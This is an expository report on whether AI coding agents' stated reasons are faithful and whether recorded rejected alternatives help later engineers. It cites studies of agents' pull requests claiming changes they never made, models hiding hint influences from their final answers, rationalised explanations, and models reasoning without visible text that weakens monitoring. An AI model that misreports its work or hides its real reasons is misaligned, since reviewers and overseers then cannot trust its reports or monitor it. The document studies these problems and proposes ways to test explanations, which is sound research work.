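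## Whether an AI system's stated reasons are the ones that shaped the design

An AI agent that makes a design choice can explain in a sentence why it rejected each alternative, which a search log does not do. Suppose an agent picks cache A and adds "Rejected: Cache C | licence forbids resale" to its commit message. The sentence is true, and any reviewer would accept it. But the agent may have dropped C because of its 900 MB footprint, or because the engineer had mentioned that she liked A, and added the licence afterwards only because the message had a field for rejected options.

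The difference matters to anyone who takes the line as evidence that the agent checks licences. If the licence played no part in the choice, the agent may later install a component with the same restriction and give an equally sensible reason for it.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it mentions a factor when, and only when, that factor changed the decision. It describes an unfaithful explanation as "a fabricated paper trail". An agent's explanation of the cache decision would be unfaithful if it left out a reason that changed the decision or included one that didn't.

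### Alternatives that agents work out and drop

Some transcripts contain alternatives that the agent wrote about before writing any code. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, ran agents on 24 small programming tasks and varied the wording of the instructions. A language model then annotated 2,801 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. It did this without being told which instructions the agent had received, and it had to quote evidence for its findings.

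When the agent was instructed to propose several approaches, compare them and then choose the best, it typically produced about 3.5 more candidate strategies per run. It worked out about three of these before dropping them. The rejected options in a decision record could come from the text where the agent did this. That text is better evidence than a list written after the code was finished, but it isn't conclusive, because a model may lean towards one answer before it writes out the others.

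The agents made no more edits to the code than usual, so they mostly considered the extra strategies without implementing them. Their reasons for rejecting them were untested predictions. Comparing strategies didn't improve the results. Agents solved 96.5% of the tasks with ordinary instructions and 95.2% when they had to consider several approaches. But almost none of the tasks depended on a choice of architecture, where a comparison is most likely to help.

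The annotator found no unused strategies in 1,934 runs, more than two-thirds of those annotated, and in another 354 it found only one. An agent that has to fill in a "Rejected" field after a run with no alternatives can leave it empty or think of something to put there.

Teams can't always keep the reasoning text. Weinberger and Hozez had to leave Claude Sonnet 5 out of this part of their study because they could not recover its reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of AI companies' documentation as of May 2026, lists OpenAI's reasoning models as providing summaries instead of the raw text, and some of Anthropic's models as omitting it by default.

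### Descriptions that don't match the code

Agents also explain their work in pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes into a project. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests with their code. Its score checked, for example, whether a description that mentioned tests came with changes to any test files. It flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, as badly mismatched. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

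The true rate is probably somewhat higher. When Gong and colleagues tested the score on 600 pull requests that people had labelled, it missed 45% of the mismatched ones, and 26% of those it flagged were false alarms. At the same error rates, about 2.4% of the whole collection would be mismatched.

The annotators also sorted 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong. The most common fault, found in 45.4%, was claiming a change that the agent never made. Another 22% left out significant changes. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a proposal isn't empty and to look for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that some of the false claims were probably plans that the agent never carried out.

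Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the others, which suggests that they noticed many of the problems. A reviewer can catch a false claim about what changed by reading the code, but the code that loads cache A doesn't show why the agent rejected C. The low mismatch rate therefore suggests that agents usually describe their changes accurately, but it is very weak evidence about their reasons.

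A good explanation does not necessarily get more scrutiny or credit than a poor one. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) found that the quality of agents' commit messages had only a limited effect on whether maintainers accepted their security changes. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to well-structured descriptions, though the changes described may also have been simpler. Neither study tested whether the reasons agents gave were their real ones.

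### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

To test a stated reason, researchers need a case where they know what changed the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) created such cases by giving 12 language models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, another model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

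The models acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same responses gave 82.6% overall. An earlier study found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, whereas Young, using blunter hints and a different judge, got 74.8% for the same model.

The kind of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79% of the time, the professor's opinion 54%, and a claim about their own earlier answer 36%. The last two kinds of hint are much more likely to come up in design work. An engineer may mention that she has always liked A, or the agent may have recommended A an hour earlier, yet the written comparison might discuss only delay.

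In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that the questions asked them to select an answer, not explain it. Either way, a decision record drafted from the agent's final message would omit influences that are visible in its reasoning.

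A model can also make the opposite error and cite a factor that had little effect on its answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. The model's reasoning treated the location as a key feature, but its answer to an altered version of the problem suggested that it had hardly relied on location.

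AI systems may soon show less reasoning for people to read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One finding is that models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

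OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links a model's ability to reason without writing the steps down to pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Models that predicted text better after that stage were also better at reasoning this way. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect, but expect that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

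Choosing among three caches is far easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem. A current model could choose A before writing anything, and the whole comparison in its transcript would then come after the choice.

### Changing the reason and running the decision again

A reviewer can check the stated reason against the agent's log in a few minutes. If the log shows that the agent never opened C's licence before installing A, the agent probably added the licence as a reason afterwards, unless the model remembered the terms from its training. But an agent can open a file and ignore what it contains, so a log showing that it opened the licence is only weak evidence that the licence affected the choice.

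A better test is to change the stated reason and see whether the choice changes with it:

1. Restore the model, instructions and files as they were just before the choice.
2. Run the decision many times without changing anything, and count how often the agent picks each option.
3. Change the one fact that the agent gave as its reason, and run the decision the same number of times.
4. Undo that change, make an irrelevant edit of similar length in the same place, and run it again.
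5. Compare the counts.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated a test much like this, with 30 runs for each version. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), which adds a random whole number below its first input to its second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. When they renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the error in only one of 30 runs, down from 26.

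The cache example needs more care, because C has two faults and fixing only one of them might not change the choice. An engineer has to vary the memory limit as well as the licence. This table gives the choice that each kind of agent should make, assuming that it otherwise prefers the shortest delay:

| C's licence | Memory limit | Agent that acts on the licence only | Agent that acts on memory only | Agent that acts on both |
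|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids resale | 512 MB | A | A | A |
| Allows resale | 512 MB | C | A | A |
| Forbids resale | 1,024 MB | A | C | A |
| Allows resale | 1,024 MB | C | C | C |

The first row is the original decision, where all three agents look the same and could have written the same commit message. In the third row, where memory is plentiful, the agent that cited the licence without basing its choice on it can be identified because it installs a cache the company can't resell. Real results would be less tidy, but if an agent picked C in 3 runs out of 30 when the licence forbids resale and in 27 when it allows it, that would still be convincing evidence that the licence affected its choice.

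An engineer can also test for an influence that the agent didn't mention. Suppose she had written "I've always liked A" in her instructions. She could change B's delay to 18 ms, so that B should win on the written criteria, and run the decision with and without the remark. If the agent picks A only when the remark is there, her stated preference influenced the choice. Deleting the remark without changing the delay would prove little, because A already wins on the written criteria.

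The best evidence on rejected options shows why the irrelevant edit in step 4 is necessary. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small language models to choose between short profiles, identify the one they had ruled out, and name what its profile lacked. In one case, a model had to find the film whose director died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, stating that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film. It kept its original choice when the added sentence was about a Chilean football season.

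An explanation can be faithful even when the decision it describes is bad. The stated reason had some influence on the decision in that case, but it was a poor reason because the question wasn't about *The Hole in the Wall*.

Across about 380 cases in the main experiment, 25 choices switched only when Rastogi supplied the missing fact, and 7 switched only when he added the irrelevant sentence. The difference is real but small, a net effect in about 5% of cases. With a second set of three models, the counts were 10 and 6, too close to show an effect. In a version with six options, an irrelevant sentence was more likely to switch the model's choice to a profile if the model had named that profile as its rejected rival. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, an experimenter could easily mistake such switches for responses to the model's stated reason.

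Two of Rastogi's other results bear on "Rejected" fields. The models gave a reason for rejecting a rival in 21% of cases unprompted and in 73% when asked, but their accuracy was about 68% either way. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the fact that the model had called missing. A reviewer can catch these errors by reading the profile.

*RFEval* (2026) describes a different intervention, which inserts contrary reasoning into the model's own and checks whether the answer changes to match. For the cache, an engineer might insert "the licence turns out to allow resale" into the agent's reasoning. This tests whether the written comparison affects the choice at all, while changing the licence file tests whether the licence does.

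All these tests measure what an agent tends to do. Rastogi accepts that rerunning a decision produces a second decision and leaves unknown whether the stated reason caused the first. An engineer can use the tendency to predict the agent's next choice, but it is only circumstantial evidence of what happened in one session last year, and Rastogi can't get even that if the vendor has withdrawn the model. Running the four versions of the cache decision 30 times each takes 120 runs before any controls, which a team might do for its choice of database but not for every commit.

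It would be easier to ask the agent what it would have done if the licence had allowed resale. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data, so they found no sign that a model has special access to its own reasons. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't improve another AI's predictions either. But Karvonen and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Mayne and colleagues, *A positive case for faithfulness*, which argues that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour.

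Training may also help. Cheah and colleagues rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted word or opinion exactly when it had changed their answer. The correlation between what influenced the models and what they mentioned rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, where 1 is a perfect match. But the improvement transferred poorly from one kind of influence to another, so a model trained to mention the influence of stray words may still not mention the engineer's influence.

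### Are people's stated reasons any better?

People also rationalise their choices. Rastogi cites an experiment in which people chose a photograph of a face and the researchers then handed them a different one. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest justified a choice they had never made. Engineers' records are often incomplete as well. Rabbi and colleagues cite research finding that about 44% of commit messages omit either what changed or why. It would be unfair to reject an agent's record for failing a standard that the lead engineer's record might also fail.

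The comparison holds when someone reads the reason in a finished document. The sentence "licence forbids resale" is evidence that the licence counts against C, but only weak evidence that the licence determined the choice, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

An AI agent's stated reasons for a design are easier to test than a human engineer's. If the agent says the licence shaped its design, the team can restart it from the same files with a different licence, as often as they like, and see whether the design changes. The lead engineer can't repeat the decision in the same way because she remembers the original licence.

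The engineer has an advantage over the agent, however, when someone simply asks about an earlier choice. She may remember reading the licence even though no document mentions it, and an old email or a colleague may confirm it. Her memory could be wrong, as Jerry Solinas's was about the elliptic-curve seeds, but it is a separate source of evidence. A new session of the agent normally has only the files and whatever transcript the team kept, so it has to reconstruct the reason from material that the engineer could read herself.

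## Whether recorded alternatives help the people and programs that come later

Suppose the cache team did keep a truthful record that included B and C and the real reason for rejecting each. Writing the record may have helped the team choose well. Reading it may help a newcomer understand the product, and may stop an engineer from making a bad change two years later. The team can benefit from writing the record even if nobody reads it, so evidence that writing helps doesn't show that reading helps too.

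Researchers have recommended all three much more than they have tested them. *Design rationale* (2008), a review of the field, concludes that in more than 30 years, many if not most research projects on rationale had received little or no empirical evaluation.

### Deciding better at the time

*Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture* notes that very few studies provide evidence on whether recording more reasons leads to better designs. An early study, *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, had discouraging results. Sutcliffe and Ryan taught QOC to about twelve software designers in 20 minutes, then gave them 15 minutes to sketch a safety device for a gas jet. The designers spent 31% of their discussion on the notation itself and only 24% on alternative designs. Eight months later, none of the seven who gave further feedback had used QOC again. They worked mostly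 on new versions of existing software, and their managers had not asked them to use QOC. The study had no group working without QOC, so it can't show whether the notation made the design better or worse.

The programming assistant Aporia lets people record decisions without using the notation. After a programmer enters a goal, Aporia asks yes/no questions about how the program should behave, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from a paper's authors. Each question comes with arguments about the answer and links to relevant code. Aporia puts the answers in an editable list and writes a set of tests for each one before an agent writes the code. Such a question has both a fact and a foil, since the names are either hidden or visible. But the agent supplies the arguments, and the programmer may have answered for some other reason.

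*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* reports a study in which 14 people (six professional engineers, six graduate students and two undergraduates) worked on a small web application for running academic conferences. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which usually works from a written plan and asks questions only occasionally. One task was to control who could see which details of a submitted paper, and the other was to give administrators a ranked list of eligible reviewers. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers varied the order of the tools and tasks.

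Aporia is designed to ask questions, so it is unsurprising that participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to a question when using it. They also made about three times as many decisions overall (95% interval 2.69 to 3.32). That count involved some judgement, because the researchers divided people's messages to Claude Code into separate decisions by hand. Nine participants said that Aporia had raised points they hadn't considered.

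The researchers did not rate the finished designs, so the study does not show whether more decisions meant better ones. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, and also added a rule to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, although the application had no data on either.

### Understanding the system afterwards

The Aporia study provides better evidence about understanding. After each task, without looking at the code or the application, participants described the policies they thought their program followed. The researchers then compared each description with the code. For example, one participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let those users open the paper itself.

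| | Aporia | Claude Code | Estimated effect of Aporia (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies described, per person | 10.93 | 10.43 | No significant difference |
| Described policies that contradicted the code | 4.7% | 12.1% | 79% less likely (45% to 92%) |
| Described policies that matched the code | 94% | 88% | 14% more likely (6% to 23%) |
| Policies in the code that the person didn't mention | 1.71 | 2.57 | 33% fewer (from 60% fewer to 12% more) |

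The drop from 12.1% to 4.7% is a reduction of about 61%. The larger estimate of 79% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the task and the order. On average, the number of wrong beliefs people held about their own program fell from roughly 1.25 to 0.5.

The fall in unmentioned policies, shown in the last row, was not statistically significant, and the interval includes a small rise. One such policy was to list reviewers alphabetically. The participant may never have thought of this as a choice, and a list of decisions can't include a choice that neither the programmer nor the agent noticed.

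Participants also rated their confidence before and after describing their program. The two ratings were closely related with Aporia (a correlation of 0.70) but not significantly related with Claude Code (0.26). Seven people voiced doubts while describing what they had built with Claude Code, and none did with Aporia. The researchers think Aporia's users had already reflected by then. The lower error rate supports this explanation, since steady confidence alone could be misplaced.

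Aporia combines questions, a list and tests, so the study can't show which of them helped. Participants rated the list 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the tests 3.3, and 11 of the 14 said they did not always look closely at the tests. More importantly for a team that wants to help its successors, the study tested whether it helps people to make their own decisions explicit. Participants described decisions from the previous half hour, and none of them had to read an old record written by a stranger.

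In Karsenty's 1996 study, designers reused an earlier solution to a mechanical engineering problem, with documents in which other people had explained its design. Sutcliffe and Ryan report that the documents answered 41% of the designers' questions. Burge and Brown, in *Rationale-Based Support for Software Maintenance*, report instead that half the questions were about the reasons for the design and that the documents answered 41% of that half, or about a fifth of the total. On either account, most questions went unanswered. Some were about how the device worked, which a record of reasons isn't meant to explain. But if Burge and Brown are right, the documents also left most questions about reasons unanswered, presumably because their writers had not foreseen what people would ask.

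Readers seem to want the rejected options. Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten (2008), in *Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation*, gave 50 students new requirements and documented decisions from imaginary designers who had left. Each student used the records for five purposes, such as checking a design or judging the impact of a change, for 250 uses in all. After each use, the student rated 13 kinds of information as useless, optional or required. Students rated the list of alternatives "required" in 72% of uses and the arguments for the decision in 67%. The need for alternatives did not differ significantly between the five purposes. These ratings are opinions, and the students may have been wrong about what helped them.

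### Changing it safely later

*Applying Empirical Software Engineering to Software Architecture* (Falessi, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2010) summarises an earlier experiment that measured performance instead. Fifty master's students had to make design decisions for a prototype after its requirements changed. Both individuals and teams decided more effectively when they had a record of the original goals and alternatives, but the record did not appear to make them more efficient. The summary gives no figure for the improvement, so it is hard to judge whether it would justify the effort of writing the record.

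In 2000, Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell asked 17 participants from industry and universities to work on changes to two complex embedded systems. On one system, people with a document explaining the design were faster and more often correct. On the other, the results were inconclusive. The document was written retrospectively, so the favourable result is also evidence that reconstructed reasons can help. Falessi and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing a clear improvement, which overstates the result.

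Burge and Brown tested SEURAT, the tool that keeps rationale alongside the code. Twenty graduate students and professionals made three changes to a five-year-old program for booking conference rooms, which several people had written in an obsolete version of Java. One group had only an ordinary programming environment, while the other also had SEURAT and the recorded reasons. The SEURAT group was faster on average, and the tool helped non-experts more than experts, but the differences were not statistically significant.

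This null result is weak evidence against records. If each group had ten people, a difference would have had to be about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Burge and Brown also mainly measured time, because the tasks were too simple for quality to vary much. Time is a poor measure of the value of a record like the cache team's, whose main benefit is preventing a bad switch.

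Larger experiments are expensive. Falessi and colleagues estimate that preparing the design and materials for one controlled experiment can take up to 3,000 hours, and experienced architects' time costs far more than students'. These costs help explain why so much of the evidence comes from students who spend a few hours on a system and don't work on it again.

### What the records cost

Falessi and colleagues observe that teams make their important decisions when they are busiest, so they put off recording the reasons and often never do it. Writers who can't tell what readers will need may also write down everything, which makes the record slow to read.

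One proposal is to record only the information that readers need for an expected purpose. Its proponents estimate that this would save about half the effort, assuming that every kind of information takes equally long to write. *The value of design rationale information* (Falessi, Briand and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar figure from two experiments with 75 students. Keeping only the items that readers needed at least half the time cut a full record by about half.

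This saving could keep the alternatives but lose the assumptions behind the decision. In the 2008 ratings, the list of alternatives scored well above a 50% cut-off, but the assumptions averaged 49%, which is borderline, so a team might drop them for some purposes. A later engineer needs an assumption such as "the servers can spare only 512 MB" to tell whether an old rejection still holds.

Answering Aporia's questions seemed to take little extra effort by comparison, since participants reported similar mental demand and effort with both tools. But three had trouble changing direction once they had set a goal, and two preferred the smoother flow of an ordinary agent. Many said they would use Aporia when they were unsure what they wanted or when the task was critical, and an ordinary agent for small edits. It seems sensible to write down alternatives in the same cases and skip them for small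 edits.

Keeping a record correct takes work beyond the time people spend reviewing it. *To Copilot and Beyond* warns that documentation is falling further behind as AI speeds up changes to the code. If an engineer replaces A without updating the record, the next reader will find an explanation of a cache that the product no longer uses.

### When an old rejection stops being right

Burge and Brown say one benefit of SEURAT is that it helps maintainers avoid trying options the team has already rejected. This saves time while the reason for the rejection holds. Once conditions change, an accurate record of the rejection can keep people from choosing the best option.

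People do defer to earlier choices. One participant in the Aporia study learned from the tool that the existing code limited each paper to three reviewers. The participant would normally have said no to such a limit, but accepted it because it was already there, even though nobody had given a reason for it. An official-looking record that lists an option as rejected could easily lead people to defer in the same way.

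The usual reply is that a good record includes the condition that led to the rejection, so a reader can tell when to try again. This works for cache C only if the record is complete. The table below compares four possible notes about C, assuming that an engineer rechecks only the conditions the note mentions.

| Two years later | Best choice | "C: rejected" | "C: over the memory limit" | "C: licence forbids resale" | Note with both reasons |
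|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit is 1,024 MB, licence unchanged | A | A | **C** | A | A |
| Limit is 1,024 MB, licence allows resale | C | **A** | C | C | C |
| Limit is still 512 MB, licence allows resale | A | A | A | **C** | A |

The mistakes are in bold. The bare rejection is safe until C becomes the best choice, and then it prevents the switch. Each note with a single reason leads to a bad switch in one case, and only the note with both reasons avoids a mistake in every case.

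So a record for this purpose needs every reason that would still rule the option out, not only the operative one. The lead engineer's decision record, shown earlier, gives both of C's faults. It would need only one more line:

> Reconsider C only if its licence allows resale and it fits within the memory limit.

SEURAT automates part of this check. In an example from Burge and Brown, the team had decided to store a conference room's building and room number as a single piece of text, partly because they assumed the customer normally combined them. When a maintainer marks that assumption as no longer true, SEURAT reassesses the options and warns that the chosen one no longer has the best support. If the maintainer then selects the rejected option, which keeps the two separate, SEURAT reports a conflict with the decision about how the program represents a room, so that decision has to change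 too.

But somebody must first notice that the assumption is false. An engineer who raises the memory limit knows she has done so and could search the records for "512 MB", but the company may not notice when C's supplier rewrites its licence. For conditions outside the team's control, a date to check again would probably be more useful than a better description. A list of conditions also can't cover everything. For example, a new version of C might need less memory, and the engineer will learn that sooner from the supplier's website than from her team's files.

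### Agents that inherit a record

A coding agent usually starts a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so it might gain more from a record of rejected alternatives than an engineer who took part in the decision. It might also be more likely than the engineer to follow a recorded rejection that is out of date.

The Aporia results suggest that recorded decisions may help an agent write code, since the agent had the list of decisions and the tests to work from. Participants' descriptions matched the code more often with Aporia than with Claude Code. This may be because the agent followed the decisions more closely or because the programmers remembered them better. The list was also only minutes old, so the agent never had to deal with an outdated entry.

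Old records are also harder to use when they are scattered through discussions. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair with Solution Design* (2024), which concerns programs that fix bugs, describes the discussions in issue logs as interleaved and noisy, with reasons expressed in many ways. A tool that extracts these reasons may label an option as rejected when the developers adopted it, as happened when researchers tried to recover the reasons for code changes. An agent given that record would then avoid the design it was supposed to maintain.

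The proposal to put rejected options in commit messages included a plan for a six-month comparison of two teams, but no results. A smaller experiment could use the table above. Researchers would give the same agent the same code in each of the three situations, with one of the four notes or no note, and ask it to make the product faster. Running each of the 15 combinations 30 times would take 450 runs. This experiment would avoid the differences between two human teams, and the agent would not remember its previous attempts.

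Such an experiment would have to include the second situation, where C has become the right choice. Otherwise, a note that made the agent always avoid C would look like a complete success. The runs without a note matter too, because an agent that already reads every component's licence before installing it would gain little from a note about C's licence, though it might still need a note to learn that the company plans to sell the product.
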